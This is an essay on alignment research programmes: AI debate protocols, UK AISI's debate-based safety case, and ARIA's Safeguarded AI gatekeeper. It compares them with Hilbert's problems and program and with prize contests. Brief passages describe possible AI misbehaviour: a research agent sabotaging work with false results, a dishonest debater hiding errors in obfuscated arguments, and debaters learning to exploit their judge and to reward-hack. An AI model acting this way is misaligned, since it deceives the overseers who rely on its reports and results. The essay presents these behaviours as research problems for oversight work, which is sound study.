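Elizabeth Barnes showed in 2020 how obfuscated arguments arise when both debaters have the same limited computing power. A dishonest debater splits an easy question into parts so difficult that neither side can find the false one, even if both know one exists. Such arguments had already appeared unprompted in experiments. In 2024, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoided this problem by dropping the repeated splitting. Their debaters write out the whole argument in advance, which for the software example would mean documenting how and why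 every piece of the code works. An honest debater can then win with limited computing power, but the method covers fewer problems and loses much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

In prover-estimator debate, a prover, Alice, again breaks her claim into subclaims. An estimator, Bob, states how probable he thinks each subclaim is, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim for which she says Bob's probability is too high or too low, and they argue about that one. If she has hidden an error where neither of them can find it, Bob can give her subclaims low probabilities and she won't be able to show which one is wrong. However, Alice also loses with some correct arguments, if their conclusion would change when the probabilities shifted slightly, because the protocol can't distinguish these from false arguments of the same kind.

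### A stricter protocol and a limit

Prover-estimator debate guarantees honesty only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's strategy. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both weaknesses for the same class of problems. In its protocol, Bob either picks one of Alice's subclaims to pursue or wins by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

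Suppose Alice claims that a statistical assumption is sound because most published papers in the area support it, and she says that two thirds of them do. If her claim is false, at most half of them really do, so she is wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks one at random from those she says are supportive, and the chance that he catches an error is at least

$$\frac{\tfrac23-\tfrac12}{\tfrac23}=\frac14$$

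After ten such picks, Bob has about a 94% chance of having caught Alice. But if Alice says exactly 50 of 99 papers support her, a single error would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. The rule about sensitivity bars her from arguing this way. Li and colleagues think this restriction is natural, because an argument made of many fuzzy human judgements shouldn't depend on any one of them.

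The number *ρ* measures sensitivity, and it is 4 in the two-thirds case. If the argument goes down *d* levels, Bob's chance of reaching an error in one attempt is at least 1/*ρᵈ*, so he needs on the order of *ρᵈ* attempts. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims over three levels, checking everything would take about 970,000 judgements, while Bob would need on the order of 64 attempts.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box, putting questions to people and assuming nothing about how they reach their answers. All earlier debate theory treated judgement this way, so debate's theorists must abandon this approach to extend the method to harder problems. Newcomers therefore have unusually clear guidance, from people inside the program, about which part of the belt to work on.

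On the theoretical side, debate looks progressive. Most revisions proved something new, and the one that covered fewer problems was at least explicit about what it gave up. Some researchers still think the theory has the wrong focus. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be at the centre of any study of scalable oversight. The guarantees describe what good strategies would achieve, but a real system has to learn those strategies from limited training.

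### Experiments by people who didn't invent debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the larger tests of debate with human judges. Most of the team worked at universities and institutes in Argentina and Europe, and none of debate's inventors took part. The team recruited 507 people for experiments on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and arranged for about half to start with a mistaken general belief. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, and then chose again.

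With debate, the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. Debate therefore helped people correct themselves, but guessing would have given 50%, so 57.6% is a weak basis for supervising a superhuman system. Groups of judges using weighted votes reached 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate hadn't covered, but that gain, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

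Debate did not bring a comparable gain in most settings when weaker AI models were the judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. These models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate had fewer errors to correct than it did with the human judges. The result still matters because developers who train with debate at scale will probably use AI judges for most of the work.

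Earlier experiments had also disagreed. Carro and colleagues report that debate helps when the debaters can see a text that the judge can't, but often doesn't when everyone has the same information. They describe the recent finding that debate training reduced reward hacking as the first of its kind, and also cite a study in which the debaters got better at mathematics but learned to exploit their judge. Lakatos wanted a programme to succeed in both theory and practice, and debate's practical successes are well behind its theorems.

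### Debate as a government research agenda

Irving left DeepMind for UK AISI in December 2023, and in 2025 AISI's new alignment team made debate one of its main subjects. The team began by outlining the safety case it would like to be able to make, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system won't cause serious harm, like those engineers write for aircraft or nuclear plants. The sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results.

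UK AISI's argument has two halves. The first requires four things: a debate protocol, a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human judgements, and some guarantee that the agent tries enough strategies in training and doesn't avoid the ones its trainers would reward. Together these would give a reward that favours honest behaviour. The second half covers deployment, when training would continue in order to correct any failures. This is acceptable only where no single mistake is a disaster. The team listed the gaps in the argument and used them as a research agenda.

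In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Jacob Pfau of UK AISI (2025) explained that the team took this approach because he hoped to turn the assumptions into precise theoretical statements or clean tests that many people could attempt in parallel. Some of the questions UK AISI posed when it opened its Alignment Project to outsiders came from these assumptions. For example, it asked whether anything like the prover-estimator results would hold for systems that reason by Bayesian inference, updating probabilities as evidence comes in. It suggested that any such result would need a weaker notion of success, because exact inference can take exponential time. A newcomer can work on that question without first deciding whether debate will make an AI safe.

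### Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of high-risk research, went further by paying outsiders to build a program's parts. David Dalrymple, who won an ELK prize and whose list of core problems was used in the Shallow Review, designed the Safeguarded AI programme and became its first director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the budget as £59 million.

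Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, started from the limits of testing. People who test a model can try only a finite number of inputs, and finding no problem tells them little about the inputs they didn't try. He wanted a proof that covers every starting condition in a large set, and proposed a "gatekeeper" to supply it. For an AI that balances an electricity grid, it would work like this:

1. Engineers and AI assistants build a *world model*, a mathematical description of the grid and of how it responds to what the AI does.
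2. They write a *safety specification* in the same language, such as an upper limit on the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing.
3. Other AI systems train a controller for the grid and search for a proof that it meets the specification.
4. A *verifier*, simple enough for people to trust, checks the proof. If the check fails while the controller is running, a more cautious backup takes over.

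Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so people don't have to trust the AI that finds it. Teams of experts would have to audit the world model, though, because people do have to trust that. If the model of a power grid leaves out the effect of a heatwave, the proof doesn't show that the grid is safe during one.

The core commitment was that people could get enough of the benefit of powerful AI while using it only inside systems with proven limits on harm. Dalrymple hoped for a scientific consensus that the approach could, in under fifteen years, make it safe to release the full potential of superhuman AI, and yield more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. He thought this would make it rational for rival countries and companies to agree to the approach.

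He divided the work by the objections he expected, giving each technical area a sceptical claim to disprove: that nobody can specify safety in the real world, that a provably safe system couldn't compete, or that nobody would use one.

| Part | Plan in 2024 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Several academic groups develop the theory; software organisations build the platform | Larger, with a further £18 million |
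| Machine learning | One institution adapts leading AI models to write world models, find proofs and train controllers, with a single award that ARIA later set at £18 million | ARIA cancelled it |
| Applications | A wide first phase, then two to four full teams in fields such as energy and transport | First-phase projects run to completion; new money goes mainly to cybersecurity |

ARIA lists 22 theory projects, led mostly by people from outside alignment research. They work on category theory, probabilistic programming and software verification at universities including Edinburgh, Oxford, Pisa and Tallinn, and two are independent researchers. ARIA asked them to jointly write a single dissertation-length definition of the languages in which everyone else would write models, specifications and proofs. Dalrymple intended to judge them largely by how much they built on one another's work.

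### The change of plan

For the machine-learning part, ARIA (2025) invited applications from new founding teams and from existing organisations willing to set up an affiliated nonprofit. It funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals for the £18 million. ARIA stopped the competition shortly before applications closed.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple described how that happened. He had told two colleagues that he would more likely than not choose none of the applicants. Every leading AI model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought AI companies would soon develop many of the abilities the programme needed without its help. One colleague asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realised this was possible, but he quickly agreed, and so did ARIA's chief executive.

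The plan for applications changed next. ARIA had meant to show that a gatekeeper was a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. It now said that events had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available", and dropped the second phase of work on power grids and similar systems. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, added that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme, which ends in 2027, would concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with software that carries mathematical proofs of its security.

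ARIA says its conviction in the vision is unchanged, but it seems to have given up the core of its 2024 plan, kept the most reusable part, and started a new program under the old name. The plan was to make powerful AI itself safe to deploy by persuading the world to use it only behind gatekeepers, and ARIA no longer expects that to happen in time. The part it kept, using AI to help prove that software such as a firewall is secure, is useful whether or not anybody ever builds a gatekeeper. ARIA's claim is fair if the core was that mathematical proof can make AI's products trustworthy, because then ARIA revised only the belt.

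The case also shows that Lakatos's framework is hard to apply while a program is still running. Members can call whatever they keep the core and whatever they drop the protective belt, and it is hard for an outsider to contradict them unless they wrote the core down at the start. Dalrymple wrote down the core in some detail, so people can argue about it.

### Whether programs shut outsiders out

Debate and Safeguarded AI are both evidence that outsiders contribute to solution programs as well as to problems. Debate's three inventors published it while working at OpenAI, and all of them later left. Researchers at DeepMind kept developing it after Irving, one of the three, had left that company too. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) came out of a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute and received Australian government funding. Carro's team also worked on debate,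 with no visible connection to the inventors.

Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, from universities in California and Texas, began as outside contributors to prover-estimator debate. They found and corrected an error in the main theorem of the first preprint, caused by its definition of a stable argument, and became co-authors. They then wrote the stricter protocol with Brown-Cohen, without any of the 2018 authors. Because they have published with Irving, they no longer count as outside contributors under a strict definition. This suggests that the definition undercounts, since outsiders who do well in a program tend to lose that status.

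Debate has still depended on Irving more than this list implies. It was a research subject at DeepMind while he was there, and it became a government research agenda after he joined UK AISI. He has since left and is now a senior scientific leader at Resolution, a nonprofit that cites his work on debate among its credentials. If he had lost interest in 2019, debate might have faded as amplification did.

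ARIA recruited outsiders in a different way, by contract. Its category theorists don't have to believe in gatekeepers to do their work. Lakatos's account predicts that they must work as though the core were true, but that can be quite easy when someone is paying them to do it. These outsiders have no say over the core, however. Three people ended a competition after a conversation and a call to the chief executive, though outsiders had spent months preparing to found an organisation for it.

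How much an outside team loses in such a change depends on who else wants its work. The theorists kept their contracts, because a language for describing complicated systems is useful with or without gatekeepers. One application team, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than eighty people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of it, and is still working with companies in that industry. The teams that applied to run the machine-learning work had designed an organisation for a single customer. People who work on a named problem don't face quite the same risk, because no manager can cancel the problem. Its originator can still move attention and money elsewhere, as ARC did when it moved away from ELK.

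### The case for naming a solution

Critics can look for specific flaws in a definite proposal. Barnes could find the obfuscated argument because Irving and colleagues had specified who speaks, who chooses the next claim and who judges. Nobody could have found it just from the question of how to supervise systems more capable than ourselves. The same precision allowed Li and colleagues to prove a limit on every protocol of a certain type, which is more informative than showing that one protocol fails. In ELK, ARC's breaker gets some of this benefit, but only after someone has proposed a strategy.

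People can also build a proposal, and some objections appear only when they do. For example, no theorem would have revealed that debate helps human judges but sometimes harms language model judges that already know most of the answers.

The strongest argument for named solution programs is probably that they help researchers coordinate. In the ELK contest, people worked separately on the whole problem, and many of them arrived at the same ideas. ARIA's 22 theory groups work on different parts of one design, so each has a reason to do work the others aren't doing and to make it fit with theirs. A shared language for world models would be a poor isolated open problem, because it would bring its inventor little benefit unless others had already committed to writing models in it, specifications about those models, and machine-checkable proofs. UK AISI's safety case similarly gives theorists a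 reason to work on otherwise obscure questions, such as ones about Bayesian inference.

It isn't yet clear whether the parts fit together, because the programme runs for another year and ARIA's published accounts of it aren't independent. A design can also coordinate many people in the wrong direction. ARIA based its plan on a forecast of how fast AI would improve, which proved wrong within two years, but luckily the 22 groups' part of the plan didn't depend on it.

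Irving seems to have drawn a similar lesson. In *Reflections on AISI*, he wrote that his new organisation would pursue a portfolio of approaches because "we don't have any single bet that is all that likely to work". This makes more sense coming from the first author of a solution program if members only have to work as though its core were true, rather than believe it. He also thought that safety teams inside AI companies had settled on too narrow a range of strategies, partly through groupthink, and that independent organisations might supply the ones that work. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports $108 million in firm funding and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. A small part of the firm funding is for alignment research elsewhere, so some of those independent strategies will now need approval from an organisation that is also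 pursuing its own.

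## Hilbert's problems and Hilbert's program

Iterated amplification and debate date from 2018 and ELK from 2021, so they are too recent to show how a named problem or program fares over decades. Mathematics has much older examples of both. The German mathematician David Hilbert (1862–1943) published a list of 23 open problems in 1900, and in 1921 he proposed a program for putting mathematics on a secure foundation. The program was his plan for solving the second problem on the list.

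### What Hilbert asked of a problem

Hilbert presented ten of the problems in a lecture in Paris on 8 August 1900 and published the full list soon afterwards. In *Mathematical Problems*, Hilbert (1900) argued that a problem's value is often impossible to judge in advance because it depends on what science gains from the problem. His example was Fermat's claim that *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. The claim seems unimportant, but trying to prove it led Ernst Kummer to ideas that became central to number theory.

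Hilbert thought a good problem should be clear enough to explain to a stranger in the street, and hard enough to tempt people but not so inaccessible that it would "mock at our efforts". A solution should take a finite number of logical steps from exactly stated hypotheses. This requirement is a test for accepting a solution, and anyone who can follow the steps can apply it.

Hilbert also counted a proof of impossibility as a solution. He was convinced that every definite mathematical problem could be either answered or proved unsolvable. In physics, centuries of failed attempts to build a perpetual motion machine led people to ask what must be true of nature if such a machine is impossible, and this question led them to the conservation of energy.

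Hilbert thought that people who looked for methods without a definite problem in mind would mostly look in vain. His own program doesn't quite break this rule, since he had his second problem in mind.

### The tenth problem: a process that doesn't exist

A Diophantine equation is a polynomial equation to be solved in whole numbers. For example, *x*² − 2*y*² = 1 has the solution *x* = 3, *y* = 2, while 2*x* + 4*y* = 7 has none, because the left side is always even. Hilbert's tenth problem was to devise a process that would determine, in a finite number of operations, whether any given Diophantine equation has a solution. Trying every combination of whole numbers isn't enough, because the search will find a solution if there is one but will never stop if there isn't.

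The answer took several people and 70 years:

1. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each gave an exact definition of a mechanical process. It follows from their work that there are sets of numbers which a computer can list one by one, but for which no computer can always decide whether a given number belongs.
2. In 1961 Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson showed that an equation can describe any listable set, provided that it may have unknowns as exponents, as in 2*ˣ*.
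3. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, a 22-year-old in Leningrad, showed how to replace those exponents with ordinary Diophantine equations.

A process that could decide every Diophantine equation could also decide membership of every listable set, which is impossible. Hilbert had asked for such a process, but by his own rule, proving that none exists also solves the problem. People he had never taught solved it 27 years after his death.

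In 1900 nobody could have recognised this answer, because nobody had an exact definition of a process. Church and Turing developed theirs to answer another of Hilbert's questions, the decision problem, which asks for a mechanical way to tell whether a formula of logic is valid. According to Zach's *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, the decision problem was one of Hilbert's main aims in the 1920s, and his school worked on it throughout the decade. So research connected with the program supplied the definition that was missing in 1900.

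### The first problem: proofs without agreement

Georg Cantor had proved that there are more real numbers (the points on a line) than whole numbers, although there are infinitely many of both. Hilbert's first problem is to prove Cantor's claim that no infinite set of real numbers has a size between those two. Hilbert called the claim "very plausible".

By 1940 Kurt Gödel had shown that the standard axioms of set theory can't disprove Cantor's claim, and in 1963 Paul Cohen showed that they can't prove it either. Both results assume that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. Cohen won a Fields Medal, but mathematicians still don't agree that he and Gödel solved the problem. Some think there is nothing more to find out. Others think the claim is either true or false and the standard axioms are too weak to decide it. They can add axioms that prove it or axioms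 that disprove it, but they have to argue about which to adopt.

Nobody disputes the proofs. The disagreement is over what the question meant, and a further proof from the same axioms won't resolve it.

### Problems too broad to finish

The sixth problem was to give axioms for the parts of physics that depend heavily on mathematics, starting with probability and mechanics. Andrey Kolmogorov's axioms of 1933 settled the part about probability. For mechanics, Hilbert suggested deriving the laws of continuous matter from the motion of atoms. Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma claimed in 2025 to have done this for fluids, starting from Newton's laws. But physicists had long since replaced Newton's laws as their basic theory, so it is unclear whether such a derivation is what the problem now requires.

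The twenty-third problem, which is broader still, is to develop the calculus of variations further. This field is about finding the curve or shape, such as the track down which a ball rolls fastest, that makes some quantity as small as possible. Hilbert admitted that this was a general problem, unlike the definite ones before it, but he included it because he thought the field deserved more attention. Many people have developed the field since, but no single result would complete the task.

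One common count gives the following tally:

| Status | Problems | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, by general agreement | 3, 7, 10, 11, 14, 17, 18, 19, 21 | 9 |
| Important results, but disagreement over whether they solve the problem | 1, 2, 5, 13, 15 | 5 |
| Several parts with different outcomes | 6, 8 | 2 |
| Unsolved, with partial results | 9, 12, 16, 20, 22 | 5 |
| Too vague to call solved or unsolved | 4, 23 | 2 |

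Other counts differ, mostly over the disputed problems.

Hilbert guessed wrong about several of his problems. The fourteenth is titled "Proof of the finiteness of certain complete systems of functions", but Masayoshi Nagata found a counterexample in 1958. For the thirteenth, Hilbert expected a certain equation to be unsolvable using only continuous functions of two variables, but in 1957 Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold showed that such functions are enough. The problems were still worth working on, since a mathematician could try to solve one while believing that Hilbert's guess was wrong.

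The first person to solve one of the problems, though, was Hilbert's former student Max Dehn, who solved the third within the year.

### The program of the 1920s

By 1920 some mathematicians wanted to give up common ways of reasoning about infinite collections. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer led them, and Hermann Weyl, one of Hilbert's own former students, had joined him. Hilbert answered in three talks in Hamburg in 1921. He wanted to keep all of classical mathematics and show that it was safe, in two steps:

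1. Write mathematics in a formal language, with a fixed set of axioms and rules, so that every proof becomes a string of symbols.
2. Prove that no such string ends in a contradiction, using only *finitary* reasoning, which deals with concrete signs that one can survey completely and never treats an infinite collection as a finished whole.

The second step had to be finitary, because a proof that relied on infinite collections would have assumed the very thing that Brouwer doubted.

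Zach (2026) works through Hilbert's preferred method in *Hilbert's Program and Infinity*. Someone claims to have derived the false statement 0 ≠ 0, and the derivation relies on the infinite only in the phrase "the smallest number with property *A*". Finding out whether any number has the property might take an endless search. The method is to first replace the phrase with 0 throughout, so that every line becomes simple arithmetic that anyone can check. A starting line can then be false only if the derivation refers to some number, perhaps 12, that has property *A* when 0 doesn't. In that case, the next step is to try 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 12, and replace the phrase with the first number that has the property. All the starting lines are now true, and valid steps can't lead from true lines to a false one, so the supposed derivation is impossible.

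Real derivations may contain many such phrases, some nested inside others, and correcting one can spoil another, so the method works only if the corrections always end. Wilhelm Ackermann, Hilbert's student, published a faulty consistency proof of this kind in his dissertation and later devised another version. In 1928 Hilbert announced that the consistency of number theory had been proved and that the proof for analysis, the theory behind calculus, lacked only an elementary theorem. Zach reports that John von Neumann later found a counterexample to Ackermann's procedure.

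By then the program had a worse problem.

### Why Gödel's theorem blocks it

In September 1930, Gödel announced the first of his two incompleteness theorems at a conference in Königsberg. The second theorem is the one that undermines Hilbert's program. Let *T* be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic.

1. Give every formula and every derivation in *T* a code number. Facts about derivations then become facts about numbers, which *T* can express.
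2. The consistency of *T* becomes a statement of arithmetic. If Pr(*x*, *y*) means that *x* is the code of a derivation of the formula with code *y*, and *c* is the code of the formula 0 = 1, the statement is

$$\mathrm{Con}_T=\forall x\,\neg\mathrm{Pr}(x,c)$$

3. Gödel constructed a formula *G* that is true exactly when *T* has no derivation of *G*. A derivation of *G* would lead *T* into a contradiction, because *T* could also prove that the derivation exists. If *T* is consistent, it therefore can't prove *G*.
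4. That argument is itself simple enough to carry out inside *T*, so *T* proves that Con*ₜ* implies *G*. If *T* also proved Con*ₜ*, it would prove *G*, which step 3 rules out. So if *T* is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. This is the second incompleteness theorem.
5. Now suppose that someone finds a finitary proof that *T* is consistent. Finitary reasoning is a small part of mathematics, and *T* is supposed to cover far more than that. It should therefore be possible to translate the proof into *T*, which would then prove Con*ₜ*, contrary to step 4.

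The last step assumes that *T* can express all finitary reasoning. Gödel and Hilbert's assistant, Paul Bernays, at first left open the possibility that it couldn't. The question was hard to settle because Hilbert had given examples of finitary reasoning but never a general definition, much as ARC has not defined "mechanistic". Zach says that since about 1934 almost everyone has accepted that the methods Hilbert's school considered finitary all fit inside ordinary arithmetic. Without an agreed definition, a defender of the program can still hope for a finitary method that doesn't fit, but nobody has found one that is widely accepted as finitary.

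Hilbert's program attracted outside contributors, and the most important of them, Gödel, showed that its goal was out of reach. Gödel lived in Vienna, and Hilbert had neither taught nor employed him. He was working on Hilbert's question, trying to prove analysis consistent, when he found the theorems. Von Neumann heard the announcement in Königsberg, worked out the second theorem for himself and wrote to tell Gödel, who already had it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program* also names Jacques Herbrand, a young French logician, among those who advanced the program in the 1920s.

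### What survived

In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen, a member of Hilbert's school, used reasoning that went slightly beyond finitary methods to prove that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. He showed how to simplify any derivation in stages until it reached a form that can't end in a contradiction. To show that this process always finishes, he gave each derivation a measure of complexity that falls at every stage.

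A small version of Gentzen's measure is a pair of whole numbers, such as (2, 5). At each stage, either the first number falls and the second can change to any whole number, or the first stays the same and the second falls. For example, (2, 5) can be followed by (1, 1,000,000). The sequence must still end, because the first number can fall only twice, but nobody can say in advance how long it will take. Gentzen's measures extend this idea through an infinite hierarchy, whose limit logicians call ε₀. His proof assumes that every descent through the whole hierarchy ends. Ordinary arithmetic can't prove this principle, so his proof doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem. Gentzen thought the principle was "indisputable", though someone who shares Brouwer's doubts might disagree.

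Gentzen's work began modern *proof theory*, the mathematical study of proofs, and many people in the field still consider themselves to be working on Hilbert's program. Some ask how much of mathematics the original plan could have covered. Sieg (1998), in *Proof theory*, calls it surprising that most of classical analysis fits in theories that are *conservative* over ordinary arithmetic, meaning that they prove nothing about whole numbers that arithmetic couldn't already prove. These theories therefore can't contain a contradiction unless arithmetic does. Other logicians have shown that particular theorems, including some important ones in analysis, can be proved in systems that finitary reasoning can justify.

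These are real successes, but they fall short of Hilbert's promise to settle the foundations of mathematics permanently. Zach also thinks the philosophical case for some of the later consistency proofs is weak. He quotes the logician Solomon Feferman, who complained that the proofs meant less to anyone outside the field as they grew more complicated. They would be hard to explain to a stranger in the street, which was Hilbert's own test.

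### Whether problems age better

Neither Hilbert's problems nor his program turned out as he expected, but people usually describe the problems as a triumph and the program as a noble failure. This is partly because Hilbert's Paris lecture counted a proof of impossibility as settling a problem. Gödel's theorem therefore arguably settles the second problem in the negative, although it ended the program in its original form. Gentzen's proof arguably settles the problem in the affirmative, because in 1900 Hilbert had asked for a direct proof of consistency and hadn't yet required it to be finitary. Mathematicians have not agreed on either reading.

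Hilbert's program also restricted the methods that could be used, and Gödel's theorem showed that the program could not succeed under that restriction. The 1900 version of the question had no such restriction, so Gentzen could use whatever methods worked.

The Weil conjectures are a cleaner example, because one group planned a route to the answer and someone else got there by another. They concern the number of solutions to equations when only remainders on division by a prime *p* matter. With *p* = 5, the equation *y*² = *x*³ + *x* + 1 has 8 solutions, and mathematicians add one more "at infinity", which makes 9. For equations of this type, the total *N* always satisfies

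$$|N-(p+1)|\le 2\sqrt p$$

so for *p* = 5 it must lie between 2 and 10. In 1949 André Weil conjectured that similarly exact laws hold for equations in any number of variables.

Bernard Dwork proved the first of the Weil conjectures in 1960 by a method that few people had expected. Alexander Grothendieck and his collaborators built an enormous theory, ℓ-adic cohomology, which gave another proof of that conjecture and proved more besides. Grothendieck planned to derive the last and deepest conjecture from further statements, which he called the standard conjectures and hoped to prove first. Pierre Deligne proved it in 1973 without them, partly by borrowing an idea from the theory of modular forms. Half a century later the standard conjectures were still mostly unproved, so Grothendieck's plan would not yet have produced a proof.

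But Deligne had been Grothendieck's student, and his proof depends on ℓ-adic cohomology. Deligne abandoned only the last part of the plan. The example supports the view that a problem can outlast a particular plan for solving it, but it gives no reason to think mathematicians could have done without the plan.

### The Langlands program

The Langlands program, one of the most successful in modern mathematics, is evidence against the lesson. It grew out of questions such as which primes divide a number of the form *x*² + 1. The prime 5 does, since 2² + 1 = 5, and so does 13, since 5² + 1 = 26, but 7 and 11 never do. Apart from 2, these are exactly the primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Rules like this come from reciprocity laws, and in his ninth problem Hilbert asked for the most general such law.

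For most equations, no rule about remainders works. In January 1967, Robert Langlands proposed in a long letter to Weil that the patterns come instead from automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions studied in a different branch of mathematics. Langlands was 30 and not yet famous, and he told Weil he could throw the letter away.

The Langlands program has since attracted several generations of mathematicians. Vladimir Drinfeld, Laurent Lafforgue and Ngô Bảo Châu all won Fields Medals at least partly for work on it. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s by establishing part of the correspondence that Langlands had predicted. In 2024 a team of nine announced a proof of a geometric version. Drinfeld, Lafforgue, Ngô and Wiles were not Langlands's students, and having his name on the program doesn't seem to have deterred them or reduced the credit they received.

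One reply is that the Langlands program is a program mainly in name. It consists largely of conjectures, which anyone may try to prove by any method, and a proof would count no matter who found it. If one method fails, the conjectures remain. Judged by the three questions that separate problems from programs in alignment, it is close to a collection of named problems. Many number theorists would now say that in his ninth problem Hilbert was asking for what Langlands later conjectured.

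This reply is mostly right, but it shouldn't be used to dismiss the Langlands case. Langlands's conjectures fit together because he expected the answers to come from automorphic forms, and a mathematician who thought those forms were irrelevant would have had no reason to join. He left open how to prove the conjectures. Hilbert's program prescribed the kind of proof, which made it easier to defeat. The better lesson is that named programs differ in how much they fix in advance, and the word "program" is a poor guide to how much.

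### Where the analogy with alignment breaks

Mathematicians agree on what a proof is, which lets them accept results from strangers. A proof can still be hard to check. *Beweisprüfer und KI*, an article in the German science magazine Spektrum, describes how Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, asked for a computer check of one of his own proofs in 2020 because nobody else knew the area well enough. Everyone involved knew what they were checking for, and after six months the check confirmed the part in question.

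The eighth problem provided a more extreme test in November 2026. It includes the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about a function that governs how the primes are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, the language for machine-checked proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that no person could read it all. Within a day, the groups that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of formal mathematics, had run the proof through several independent checkers. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their statement that they had "full confidence" in it. Alpöge said that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument.

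The checkers could show only that the code proved some formal statement, so somebody also had to confirm that the statement was the Riemann hypothesis. This was fairly easy because Mathlib already contained a definition. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), a report in Chinese, says that Alpöge's definition matched it exactly. Acceptance still involves people to some extent. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, continued to list it as unsolved on 22 November.

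ELK has no such definition to match because its originators never defined knowledge formally. The amateur attempt to restate alignment problems in Lean failed at this step. A proof checker would not help until researchers agreed on which statements it should check.

This difference has exceptions on both sides. Hilbert's fourth and twenty-third problems are as hard to judge solved or unsolved as anything in alignment, and the argument over his first problem resembles Wentworth's imagined argument over embedded agency. In alignment, Li and colleagues' theorem on the limits of debate protocols is ordinary mathematics, which an outsider could check without having an opinion about AI. Precise statements come with a shared test, and mathematics has many more of them than alignment does.

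Hilbert's reputation is the other difficulty. By 1900 he had transformed one branch of algebra and written an influential book on geometry, so people had reason to listen when he said that a problem mattered. Weyl later wrote that solving one of the problems put a mathematician in the "honors class". Most other people's lists have had far less influence. William Thurston's 24 questions of 1982 are an exception, and mathematicians settled 22 of them within about 30 years, but Thurston was also the leading figure in the field they covered. Langlands shows that someone less famous can succeed, though he did write to Weil, who could judge the idea and pass it on.

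Hilbert's reputation can't explain why his problems and his program fared differently, since he was no less eminent in 1921. But it does make his list a poor guide to how many strangers would take up a problem from a small nonprofit. The list is also a poor guide to alignment problems because the timescales differ. The tenth problem was open for 70 years, and the people working on it had no deadline, whereas Christiano and colleagues wanted a solution to ELK before AI systems overtook the people supervising them.

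## Prize-backed problems and who solves them

Hilbert's reputation was enough to draw mathematicians to his 23 problems without prize money. A less influential sponsor can offer an *inducement prize*, a promise to pay whoever solves a stated problem.

Under an ordinary research contract, the sponsor has to pick a researcher, and usually a method, before anyone knows what will work. It pays even if the work fails, and it can't easily tell whether the researcher was unlucky or idle. With a prize, the sponsor describes the result it wants and pays only if someone delivers it. Entrants choose their own methods and bear the cost of failure. A prize works only if the sponsor can describe the result well enough to recognise it.

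Companies make this bargain regularly on InnoCentive, a website that grew out of the drug company Eli Lilly in 2001. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 scientific problems that 26 companies had posted there, most of them after their own laboratories had failed to solve them. The typical prize was $25,000. On average, about 240 people read a problem's full statement and 10 submitted a solution, for roughly 1,640 submissions in total. The companies accepted 75 submissions, declared 49 problems solved, and paid no prize for the other 117.

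### What more entrants add

Suppose that a contest scores every entry between 0 and 1, that all scores in that range are equally likely, and that the entries are independent. The best of *n* entries scores below *x* only if all of them do, which has probability *xⁿ*. The expected best score is therefore

$$\int_0^1(1-x^n)\,dx=\frac{n}{n+1}$$

The expected best score is 0.857 with six entries and 0.995 with 197, the number ARC received for ELK. These figures are illustrative and don't estimate the results of ELK or any other contest. Similar entries add little because if 197 people submit copies of the same six ideas, the expected best score is only 0.857. Many of the ELK entries did overlap.

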